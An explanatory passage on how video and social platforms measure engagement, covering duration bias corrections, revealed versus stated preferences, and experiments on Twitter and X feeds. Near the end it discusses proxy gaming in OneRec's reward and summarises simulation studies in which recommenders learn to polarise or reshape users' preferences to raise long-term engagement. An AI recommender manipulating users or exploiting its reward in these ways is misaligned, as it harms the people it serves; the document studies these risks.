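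Dwell time would rank the kettle videos better than clicks in one respect, because it would put the clear guide, with 147 minutes, above the teaser, with 80. But it would put the rambling guide first, with 300 minutes, because viewers stay longer when the instructions come late. That guide satisfies only half as many people as the clear one.

A confusing page has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm", spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page and, according to the judges, left dissatisfied. They estimated that on the hardest pages, the most likely duration of a dissatisfied visit was over 50 seconds, so the 30-second rule would count a typical dissatisfied visit as a success. If two pages contain the same facts, a ranking by dwell time may favour the one that explains them badly.

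Time spent is also misleading when a tab is left open and nobody is reading. If someone opens a recipe, answers the phone and returns 20 minutes later, a simple log records as much time for the page as 40 half-minute readings would. Platforms can largely fix this by stopping the clock when the page is hidden or the user is inactive, and by capping very long visits. These measures don't help with confusing pages, because the reader is there and trying to understand.

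Short visits can also mislead. A person who wants to know when a shop closes may find the answer in five seconds and leave happy, but the log would look the same if they had seen at once that the page was useless. One satisfied searcher in the study by Kim and colleagues needed only 19 seconds to find out what to serve with chicken parm. Digiday objected that Facebook's 2014 change might penalise publishers that deliver news efficiently. YouTube has acknowledged the same problem with video, and Tubefilter (2021) reports that its systems allow for viewers who are satisfied after watching only a small part. Search engines can treat a reworded query as a clue that the user was not satisfied, but someone scrolling through a feed usually hasn't entered a query.

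The hardest case for watch time is a video that someone watches attentively and later regrets. In YouTube's post on recommendations, Goodrow says he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Park and colleagues found that people watched a larger share of a video when it had more likes per view, but also when it had more negative comments. They could not tell what caused the second pattern, and a sad or infuriating video may still be worth watching, but the findings show that long viewing can accompany quite different reactions. Measuring watch time more accurately would not separate these reactions, so YouTube also surveys viewers about the videos they have watched.

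## How item length distorts watch time, and how to correct for it

Suppose a user watches a 10-second clip to the end, then leaves a 5-minute video after 60 seconds. The video did six times better by raw watch time, but the clip did five times better by completion rate, the share of a video that the user watched (100% against 20%). Neither comparison is fair, because one viewing of the clip could not last more than 10 seconds, however much the user enjoyed it, and finishing the longer video would have taken thirty times as long.

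Watch time depends on a video's length as well as the viewer's interest, so treating it as a measure of interest introduces duration bias. Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, analysed a sample of videos up to 60 seconds long from WeChat Channels, a short-video service. Average watch time rose with a video's length, while the average share watched fell. They then trained seven recommendation models to predict watch time and compared them with a simple rule that recommends the longest videos first to every user. The model that collected the most watch time beat this rule by only 1.6%. It also recommended nearly as many videos that users left within 2 seconds as a random order did (3,550 against 3,850).

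These recommendations included very few short videos. With one standard model, 60-second videos made up more than half of all recommendations, and videos under 20 seconds made up less than 1.5%.

### Duration affects what people see and how long they watch

In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) draw a causal diagram connecting the user, the video, its duration and watch time.

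| Cause → effect | Why it occurs | What a correction should do |
|---|---|---|
| User and video → watch time | People watch for longer when a video interests them | Keep it |
| Duration → watch time | If two videos interest a user equally, the longer one tends to collect more time | Keep it |
| Duration → which videos people see | A system that aims for watch time promotes long videos | Remove it |

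Duration is a confounder because it affects both the thing under study (which video a user sees) and the outcome (how long they watch). The last effect in the table also reinforces itself, because a system that promotes long videos fills its log with views of long videos, and the next model learns mainly from those. At Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video platform where most of these researchers worked, the videos people saw shifted progressively towards longer ones over 11 months.

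The standard remedy, backdoor adjustment, estimates watch time separately at each duration and then averages over all durations:

$$E[W \mid do(U,V)] = \sum_d P(D=d)\, E[W \mid U,V,D=d]$$

Here $U$ is the user, $V$ the video, $D$ the duration and $W$ the watch time. $do(U,V)$ means the analyst imagines choosing the user and the video directly, so that duration no longer influences which videos appear. Because a real video has only one duration, Zhan and colleagues simplify the average by dividing videos into groups of similar length and using the estimate from the video's own group.

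### Percentiles within a duration group

They call their method D2Q (Duration-Deconfounded Quantile-based prediction). It has four steps:

1. Sort the logged views by video duration and cut them into groups of equal size.
2. Replace each watch time $w$ with its percentile in its group $k$, written $F_k(w)$. This is the share of views in the group that lasted $w$ seconds or less.
3. Train a single model $h(u,v)$ on all the groups to predict this percentile from the user and the video.
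4. For a new video, predict the percentile and convert it back into seconds, using $\hat{w} = F_k^{-1}(h(u,v))$.

To apply this to the example, suppose the log holds ten views in each group. The figures are invented, and the two views from the example are in bold.

| Group | Watch times in seconds |
|---|---|
| 10-second clips | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, **10** |
| 5-minute videos | 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 40, **60**, 300 |

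All ten clip views lasted 10 seconds or less, so the full viewing has a percentile of 1.0. Nine of the ten views in the other group lasted 60 seconds or less, so the 60-second view has a percentile of 0.9. The scores now reflect that both users watched for longer than most people do with videos of similar length.

Percentiles also change which errors count most in training. If the model predicts 90 seconds for the 60-second view, the squared error is 900. If it predicts 1 second for the full viewing of the clip, the squared error is only 81, even though the viewer stayed and the prediction fits someone who left at once. Training on seconds therefore gives more weight to errors on long views. In percentiles, the first squared error is 0, because no logged view lasted between 60 and 90 seconds, and the second is 0.81 out of a possible 1.

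In the fourth step, Zhan and colleagues rank videos by predicted seconds, so the 5-minute video's 0.9 becomes 60 seconds, the clip's 1.0 becomes 10, and the 5-minute video comes first. They do this deliberately, to keep the direct effect of duration on watch time. D2Q aims to predict watch time more accurately at every length, but its ranking still favours longer videos when interest is equal. A platform that wants to treat lengths equally has to rank by percentile.

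Zhan and colleagues tested D2Q on 1.35 billion views by 47 million Kuaishou users. A model that predicted seconds directly put 68.4% of pairs of views in the right order of watch time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their adaptation of a method that YouTube engineers published in 2016 reached 69.4%, and D2Q with 30 duration groups reached 71.5%. D2Q with a single group, and therefore no correction for length, already reached 70.8%, so most of the gain did not come from the groups. The groups mattered more for accuracy in seconds. They cut D2Q's average error from 36.5 to 26.5 seconds, compared with 28.2 for the direct model. Using 100 groups gave worse results than 30, because percentiles from smaller groups are less reliable.

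### Watch-time gain

Zheng and colleagues also compare each view with others in its duration group, but they measure the distance from the group's average:

$$\text{WTG} = \frac{w - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of watch time in group $k$. The clips in the example have a mean of 6.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.82, so the full viewing has a watch-time gain of 0.97. For the 5-minute videos, the mean is 46.3 and the standard deviation is 86.4, so the 60-second view has a gain of only 0.16.

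The clip is now far ahead, although the percentiles were close, because the one person who watched all 300 seconds raises both the mean and the standard deviation. If that person had left after 100 seconds, the 60-second view would have a gain of 1.12, while its percentile would still be 0.9. A sample of ten exaggerates the effect, but real watch times also have long tails, and means and standard deviations are sensitive to them. Also, a single viewing of the clip can never score above 0.97, while a full viewing of the 5-minute video scores 2.94.

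Training a model to predict the gain instead of seconds does not guarantee that it ignores length, because other inputs, such as a video's category, can reveal it. DVR (Debiased Video Recommendation) therefore removes duration from the inputs and adds a second model, which tries to guess the duration from the first model's predictions. The first model trains to minimise

$$L_{\text{WTG}} - \alpha L_D$$

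where $L_{\text{WTG}}$ is its own prediction error, $L_D$ is the second model's error in guessing the duration, and $\alpha$ sets how much the latter counts. The first model therefore does better when its predictions give away less about length.

With the simplest of the seven models, DVR raised the average gain of the top ten recommendations from 0.02 to 0.13 on WeChat data and from 0.06 to 0.21 on Kuaishou data. These results are partly circular because DVR is trained to improve the same measure used to score it. The number of flops, which is more independent evidence, fell by about 7% on WeChat data and 10% on Kuaishou data. Zheng and colleagues did not run a live test.

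### When the video ends before the interest does

Five of the ten clip views in the example ran to the end, and D2Q gives all five a percentile of 1.0. Some of these users may have loved the clip, while others may just have let 10 seconds pass. How such ties are counted can change which video ranks higher. If the percentile counted all the shorter views but only half of the equal ones, the clip would score 0.75 and the 5-minute video 0.85, which reverses their order.

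Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, start from these full viewings. In two public datasets, they found that when users finished a video, they liked or forwarded it more often if it was long. Finishing a short video is therefore weaker evidence of interest. They define the counterfactual watch time $w^c$ as the time the user would have watched if the video had been long enough. The log contains only the smaller of this intended time and the duration $d$:

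$$w = \min(w^c, d)$$

The user stopped the 5-minute video after 60 seconds, so that was the intended watch time. For the clip, the log shows only that the intended time was at least 10 seconds. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Zhao and colleagues borrow a solution from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such incomplete durations.

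To turn intended time into interest, they assume that each further second of a video brings the viewer less enjoyment but costs the same effort. The total reward from watching for $t$ seconds is $\omega \log(t+1)$, and the total cost is $ct$. A rational viewer stops when another second would cost more than it brings, which happens when $\omega/(t+1) = c$, or $t = \omega/c - 1$. They then set $\omega = 1/(-\log r)$, where $r$ is an interest score between 0 and 1, so that higher interest means a higher initial reward. Solving for $r$ gives

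$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{c\,(w^c+1)}\right)$$

With $c = 0.05$, the 60-second view implies an interest of 0.72, and the clip implies an interest of at least 0.16. These values depend heavily on $c$, which the designer chooses. At $c = 0.5$, they would be 0.97 and at least 0.83.

During training, the model loses points if its prediction for the 5-minute video is too far from 0.72 in either direction. For the clip, it loses points mainly for predictions that are too low. How far above the minimum the prediction ends up depends on what the model has learned from other users and videos. The five measures so far treat the two views quite differently:

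| Measure | 10-second clip, finished | 60 seconds of a 5-minute video | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw watch time | 10 s | 60 s | 5-minute video |
| Completion rate | 100% | 20% | Clip |
| Percentile in duration group | 1.0 | 0.9 | Clip |
| Watch-time gain | 0.97 | 0.16 | Clip |
| Counterfactual watch time | At least 10 s | 60 s | Unknown |

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on the two public datasets and on data from a commercial video platform. The next table shows how often each method correctly ordered a pair of views by watch time when used with the simplest of three recommendation models.

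| Dataset | Views that ran to the end | Direct prediction of seconds | Percentile | Watch-time gain | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | 17.5% | 68.3% | 64.6% | 66.6% | **71.4%** |
| WeChat | 45.5% | 69.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% | **71.3%** |
| Commercial platform | 32.8% | 80.8% | 81.7% | 81.6% | **83.3%** |

On both public datasets, the two group-based corrections ordered views less well than no correction. Zhao and colleagues blame the many finished views in the WeChat data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened on KuaiRand, which has the fewest finished views. The results also depend on the recommendation model, since the percentile method came first on WeChat, at 72.1%, with another of the three models.

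They also tested whether the methods rank videos by interest. The data didn't record users' interest, so they counted a user as interested if the view lasted longer than 70% of all views, or if the video was too short for that and the user finished it. The counterfactual method did best by this standard in nearly every comparison. However, the standard is calculated from watch time, and it counts every finished short clip as a sign of interest, which is the assumption the method was supposed to correct.

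The time a user would have kept watching also makes more sense as a measure for some videos than for others. It suits a cooking video that stops halfway through the recipe. But it is hard to say what a longer version of a 10-second joke would contain, and a user may love the joke without wanting more.

### How the definition of success changes what people see

Many recommenders predict whether a view will count as successful, rather than predicting watch time as a continuous quantity, so they need a definition of success. *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms* (Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra, 2023) compared several definitions using a week of data from the Indian company ShareChat, with 41 million users and 14.5 million Hindi videos.

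Two simple definitions give opposite verdicts on the example. If success means watching for more than 20 seconds, the 5-minute video succeeded, and a single viewing of the clip could never have done so. If it means watching more than half the video, the clip succeeded and the 5-minute video failed. Saket and colleagues also tried graded scores. The one they favoured combines watch time $w$ with its percentile $q$ among videos of the same length, to the nearest second:

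$$\sqrt{\log(1 + w\,q)}$$

This score still includes $w$, so it ranks the 60-second view above the finished clip. It is a compromise between raw watch time and a full correction.

Saket and colleagues trained the same kind of recommendation model on each definition. The model trained on the definition based on half the video recommended shorter videos, while the one trained on the logarithm of watch time tended to recommend longer ones. The 20-second rule labels more views of long videos as successful, yet they report that the model trained on it favoured short videos, and they do not explain why.

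Compared with the half-video rule, the combined score also led to more recommendations of politics and news, whose videos are longer than those in other categories. A seemingly technical choice about labels can therefore change how much political content a platform shows.

With the combined score, the model also found more of the videos that users went on to like. On a day of data it had not seen, it retrieved 41.3% of them, compared with 39.4% with the half-video rule. The combined score also correlated more strongly with retention, but all the correlations were weak, at around 0.1, and Saket and colleagues point out that they don't establish a cause. The researchers did not test the definitions on a live feed.

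### Comparing a view with the same person's other views

A minute of a 5-minute video means more from someone who usually leaves after 5 seconds than from someone who usually stays for two minutes. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, take this into account by calculating two percentiles. The video-side percentile compares a view with other people's views of the same video. The user-side percentile compares it with the same user's views of other videos of similar length. With equal weights, the combined score is

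$$Q = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(Q_{\text{user}}) + \Phi^{-1}(Q_{\text{video}})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the 60-second view has a video-side percentile of 0.9, but this user typically gives such videos about a minute, so that its user-side percentile is 0.5. The combined score is then 0.82.

On KuaiRand data, averaging the two models' watch-time predictions ordered 71.8% of pairs correctly with the simplest network, compared with 71.0% for the counterfactual method and 68.9% for D2Q. Liu and colleagues also prove that the average video-side percentile is one half for every video. This removes the influence of length and popularity, which they present as an advantage, but it also removes the video's general quality. If nearly everyone watches most of one video and nearly everyone leaves another within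 seconds, the typical viewer of each still has a video-side percentile of about 0.5. The user-side percentile keeps the difference because it compares videos with each other.

Duration groups have a milder version of the same flaw. If people get more from 5-minute tutorials than from 10-second clips, ranking by percentile within duration groups discards that difference along with the bias, because the average percentile is the same in both groups. Watch time alone cannot show how much of the gap between short and long videos is bias and how much is value. Designers who correct a text judge's scores for length face the same problem.

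Kuaishou's OneRec also uses the user-side percentile as a training reward. OneRec is a generative recommender, a single model that produces recommendations directly instead of searching for candidates and then ranking them. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the system groups the videos in a user's history by duration, finds the percentile of the new video's watch time within the matching group, and uses this as the user's preference score in reinforcement learning. If the user had watched nine of ten earlier 5-minute videos for less than a minute, a 60-second view of another would earn a high reward.

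The first version of OneRec relied on a reward model in this phase. The report argues that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking, the term in reinforcement learning for gaming the reward. These rewards remove one source of it, because the recommender can no longer exploit a reward model's errors. But playing time is still a proxy, used because almost every view provides it and because it correlates closely with time in the app and with how long users remain active over a week. A recommender could still earn the reward by holding people's attention with videos they later regretted.

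### Correcting the predictions instead of the measure

Some recent work corrects watch-time predictions without trying to remove the effect of length. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) developed *DADF* (Distribution-Aware Debiasing Framework) at Kuaishou, where the existing watch-time model overestimated short views and underestimated long ones. DADF leaves that model unchanged and adds a second model to correct its predictions. Some of the error is unavoidable because no model can foresee everything that makes a person leave early. The second model is meant to correct the part that the available information can predict.

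The second model learns a multiplier:

$$B = \frac{\text{observed watch time}}{\text{original prediction}}$$

If the existing model predicted 40 seconds for the 60-second view, the multiplier is 1.5. Extreme multipliers could dominate training, so DADF first compresses them, by a different amount for each duration group. A separate component for each group then estimates the multiplier from information about the user and video and from predictions of other kinds of engagement.

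DADF reduced the average error in seconds by 4.3% across seven existing models and two public datasets, and by 12.6% on Kuaishou's own logs. Like D2Q, it better predicts how many seconds a user will watch. Yang and colleagues state that it does not estimate interest separately from the effect of duration, despite the word "debiasing" in its name. If the forecast for the 5-minute video rises from 40 seconds to 60, the clip falls further behind in a ranking by watch time.

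### Better measurement, longer watching

Four of these methods have been tested live, but on different platforms and against different baselines, so the figures in the table do not show which method is best.

| Method | Change in watch time | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| D2Q | +0.75% | No significant change in likes, follows, shares or comments |
| Counterfactual watch time | +2.9% | Valid views +2.5%, click rate +0.3% |
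| Relative advantage, both percentiles | +0.32% | Days active +0.03%, skip rate −0.86% |
| DADF, in the main ranking stage | +0.65% | Completion rate +0.47%, views of 3 seconds or less −0.48% |

Small percentages matter at Kuaishou's scale. Zhan and colleagues say a typical improvement to its algorithms adds about 0.1% to watch time, and their test group contained over 15 million people. Their test lasted only 24 hours, though, while the tests of the counterfactual method and DADF each ran for a week. Kuaishou later deployed both D2Q and DADF, using DADF for all of its traffic.

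The corrections help a platform find videos that people watch for longer, and the fall in very short views suggests fewer obvious mismatches. But these tests mainly measure success by watch time, which is the proxy, and the other results give limited support for a gain in value. In the D2Q test, the older YouTube-style method raised likes by 1.0%, outside the range that Zhan and colleagues attribute to chance. D2Q raised watch time four times as much as the older method did, but it raised likes by only 0.25%, within that range. Relative-advantage debiasing is the only one of the four with a reported effect on retention, a gain of 0.03%, or about one extra active day in 3,400.

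Users were not asked in any of the tests whether they were glad to have watched, and correcting for length does not show whether they were. If the two kettle guides with the same title both run for 12 minutes, for example, they belong to the same duration group. The rambling guide, which held its viewers about twice as long but satisfied half as many, then has the higher typical percentile, watch-time gain and intended watch time.

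## Engagement that users do not endorse

Ranking by engagement relies on an inference from behaviour to wants: a user watched a video to the end, so the user wants more videos like it. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. A stated preference is what people say they want. The inference needs three premises:

1. The user chose the item.
2. People choose what they want.
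3. What they want does not depend on what the platform has already shown them.

Users do choose items, but only from what the platform offers, and with autoplay on, the next video starts without any choice.

People also choose things that, on reflection, they do not want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may have loved them, or may wish the host would move the bowl. A host who judges only by what guests eat will refill it either way. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

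The third premise fails when a feed changes people's tastes. If a month of football clips turns a casual viewer into a fan, the viewer's later clicks on football partly reflect the recommender's influence.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the chips example into a mathematical model. They assume the platform is only trying to make users happy, so any harm in the model comes from the platform misreading users' behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

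In the model, a user viewing a stream of items has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue, taking into account that the impulsive self may take over again later. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities determine the user's behavior.

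| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar v$ | Value | Average value of an item to the reflective self, while it still wants more |
| $q$ | Span | Probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| $p$ | Moreishness | Probability that an item makes the impulsive self go on to the next |
| $W$ | Outside option | What the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere |

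A session has two phases. As long as the reflective self wants more, each item brings a net value of $\bar v - W$, and this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. The user then has nothing more to gain but stays until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs the user $W$. The expected net value $S$ and session length $T$ are therefore

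$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected net value is negative, the user stays away, and both are zero.

Suppose the outside option is worth 1 per item, an item is worth 2, and the span is 0.8. Without moreishness, the user views five items and gains 5. With a moreishness of 0.75, the user views three more items, each at a loss of 1, and gains 2 overall. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish. In the last two columns, moreish items are also more enjoyable, so an item's value is 2 plus its moreishness.

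| Moreishness | Items viewed, value fixed | Net value, value fixed | Items viewed, value rising | Net value, value rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | **6.5** |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 5.75 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the value per item is fixed, increasing moreishness lengthens the session and makes the user worse off, until the user quits. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then suddenly drops to zero. When the value per item rises with moreishness, some moreishness is good for the user. Net value peaks at a moreishness of about 0.55, but engagement keeps growing until about 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in both cases, the content with the highest engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

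A longer session can also mean the content has improved. If the platform raises the span from 0.8 to 0.9 and the value from 2 to 2.1, with no moreishness, the user views ten items and gains 11. If it instead raises moreishness from 0 to five sixths, the user also views ten items but gains nothing. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell them apart.

### When longer sessions mean less value

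In the model, the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable content for only two reasons. Either the most engaging content is more moreish, or it has a longer span but a lower value per item.

A longer span can make worse content more engaging, even for a user with perfect self-control. Suppose content with a value of 3 and a span of 0.8 competes with content with a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.9, and neither is moreish. The first holds the user for five items and yields a net value of 10, while the second holds the user for ten items and yields 5. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short, simple one would have been enough. Viewers of the rambling kettle guide also chose to stay.

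Conversely, maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If moreishness never exceeds $\alpha$ and the value per item always stays within $\beta$ of some typical value $v_0$, the user loses at most

$$2\beta\, E[T_S] + \frac{\alpha (v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $T_S$ is the session length with the content that is best for the user. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.05$, $v_0 = 2$ and a session of five items, the loss is at most 0.73, from a net value of about 5.

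The number of recommendations on the screen also matters. In an extended version of the model, the user picks from several previews, and any of them can tempt the impulsive self. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%. More options also let the reflective self find something better, so adding them can raise or lower the value the user gets. A platform that sets the number by testing for engagement will tend to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues also found a case where it would show too few.

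### How a platform could tell the difference

Behaviour within a session is ambiguous, so the platform needs other evidence, such as surveys of users after sessions of different lengths. If span is greater than moreishness, most very long sessions are long because the user still wanted more, so beyond some point, longer sessions are worth more. If moreishness is greater, most are long because the user could not stop, and beyond some point, longer sessions are worth less. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The reasoning about span and moreishness also applies to the tails of target and error in a proxy.

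The platform could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay. In the model, users consume an average of $p/(1-p)$ more items than they wanted, where $p$ is the content's moreishness, so an average excess of three items implies a moreishness of 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making this excess a new target, because it is zero for users who never visit, and some moreish content is worth the extra time.

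Some evidence does not require a survey:

- **Number of visitors.** If a change lengthens sessions but fewer people open the app, the remaining users may be staying for longer without gaining more.
- **Breaks.** A reminder to take a break gives the reflective self a chance to leave. It has little effect on users who still want more, so if many leave at that point, moreishness was probably keeping them.
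- **Autoplay.** If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

All of these depend on assumptions about how a feature affects people. For example, a user might leave at a break because the reminder was annoying. The model is also quite simple. In it, every item comes from the same distribution, the user's tastes never change, and the user correctly estimates how much a visit will be worth. Someone who underestimates the pull of the feed would keep coming back even when the visits weren't worth it, instead of quitting.

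### An audit of Twitter's timeline

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement-based feed shows them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The chronological set serves as a baseline that reflects the user's choices about whom to follow.

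Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also answered questions about its leaning, its hostility and how it made them feel about their own political side (the in-group) and the other side (the out-group). Milli and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

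The table shows how tweets from the engagement-based timeline differed from those in the chronological one, in standard deviations of the latter.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Animosity towards the reader's out-group or in-group | Not asked | +0.24 |
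| Reader's feeling towards the out-group | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards the in-group | Not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one, and it made them feel a little happier (+0.12) but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The overall preference does not support the view that engagement ranking generally shows people things they dislike. For political tweets, however, users preferred the chronological selection, even though Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

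Reader ratings could have reflected the readers' own politics, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets, with similar results. A more serious limitation is that the audit captured a single moment, and rating twenty tweets one by one is quite unlike scrolling past most of them. The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

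In an exploratory analysis, the researchers then used the roughly twenty tweets they had collected for each user to build a third timeline. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one.

However, the timeline ranked by stated preference became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side, and less hostile mostly by dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking this way may therefore show people more of what they already agree with. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to decide between equally preferred tweets, hostile content fell sharply without this effect. They had only about twenty tweets per user to choose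 from, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil tweets from the other side.

### Later experiments on X

Three later experiments changed what people saw in everyday use, whereas the audit only compared tweets. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension and a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed during the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of X, Facebook and Reddit. These rankings promoted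 content such as constructive posts and reliable news.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Engagement on X | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down for a week | No significant change | Less anger (−5.1 points out of 100) and sadness (−3.7) while scrolling |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed replaced by X's algorithm for seven weeks | +0.14 SD | No significant change in wellbeing |
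| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, for up to six months | +0.32 minutes a day | Slightly worse experiences, across all three platforms |

In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts down also made feelings towards the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made those feelings 2.5 points colder. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in a survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than other political ones. An algorithm could therefore amplify hostility by favouring political posts in general.

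Gauthier and colleagues provide the clearest case of engagement rising without a visible gain for users. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more but were no more satisfied with their lives. However, life satisfaction is a very broad measure, and a better feed might not change it much in seven weeks.

The alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues slightly reduced affective polarization (dislike of the other party relative to one's own). They raised time on X but reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, so the results do not fit a simple conflict between engagement and value. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, which suggests that they do not necessarily enjoy content that researchers consider good for society. The research team does not know why X differed. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that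 X had become so infuriating that people stayed longer when the feed gave them a respite.

These experiments cover feeds from 2023 to early 2025, and X has since reduced the weight of replies relative to likes. Finding out whether the current feed still favours anger as much would require a new audit.

### When the recommender changes what people want

So far, the user's wants have stayed the same while the recommender misread them. A recommender can also gain by changing them.

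Suppose a user watches half of all gardening videos that the platform recommends. The user watches only 30% of political commentary at first, but 80% after 20 recommendations of it. These figures are invented. A recommender that maximises the chance of the next view always recommends gardening. One that maximises views over the next 100 recommendations compares two plans:

- Gardening throughout gives 100 × 0.5 = 50 views.
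- Commentary throughout gives 20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.8 = 70 views.

The recommender shows commentary, which gets fewer views at first but makes the user easier to engage later. This produces more total views once the recommender optimizes over more than about 33 future recommendations. It can learn to do this if its objective includes future views and it learns that early recommendations affect them, even if nobody programs it to change the user's interests.

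Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs, which for a recommender are its users and their interests. They show in toy environments that a change to the training method can lead a system to exploit such shifts, even if its designers meant it to optimise only for immediate results. One such change is meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system learns and can select for whatever raises performance over a longer period. Their remedy is to move learning systems between copies of the environment, so that a system does not benefit from changes it has caused.

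Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, focus on recommenders' incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They train a model on past interactions to predict, before deployment, how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. The designer then defines which changes are safe, such as those that would have happened without the system's interference, and penalises the recommender for going beyond them. In simulations, penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

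In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a recommender of political content that learned by trial and error to maximise long-term engagement. It consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, because they then engaged more reliably with later recommendations that matched their new views. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this user tampering.

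The experimental evidence in all three papers comes from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. It shows that an optimiser with a long enough horizon will exploit users who are easy to change, but not that real people are as easy to change or that any deployed recommender has learned to do this. The rankers described earlier mostly predict the immediate response to each item, so their training rewards planning ahead less. But a company can select for recommenders that exploit changes in users without using a planning algorithm, by repeatedly keeping the updates that raise retention over several months.

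The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues provides field evidence that a feed can change later choices, which is one part of the argument. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events, and they started following a larger number of conservative political activists. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts, contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched.

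Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably in part because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so unmeasured differences between them may also contribute. The experiment undermines the premise that a follow reflects a preference the platform did not help form, though it does not show that X's algorithm changed users in order to engage them.

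### Why reflective answers are not automatically the true preference

What people say on reflection, like their behaviour, can be an unreliable guide to what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's value, but this is an assumption of their model, not a finding. Someone who says they want to watch lectures in the evening but always picks comedy may lack self-control, or they may enjoy the comedy after a long day and describe in surveys the person they would like to be. The viewing log and the survey answers would look the same in either case.

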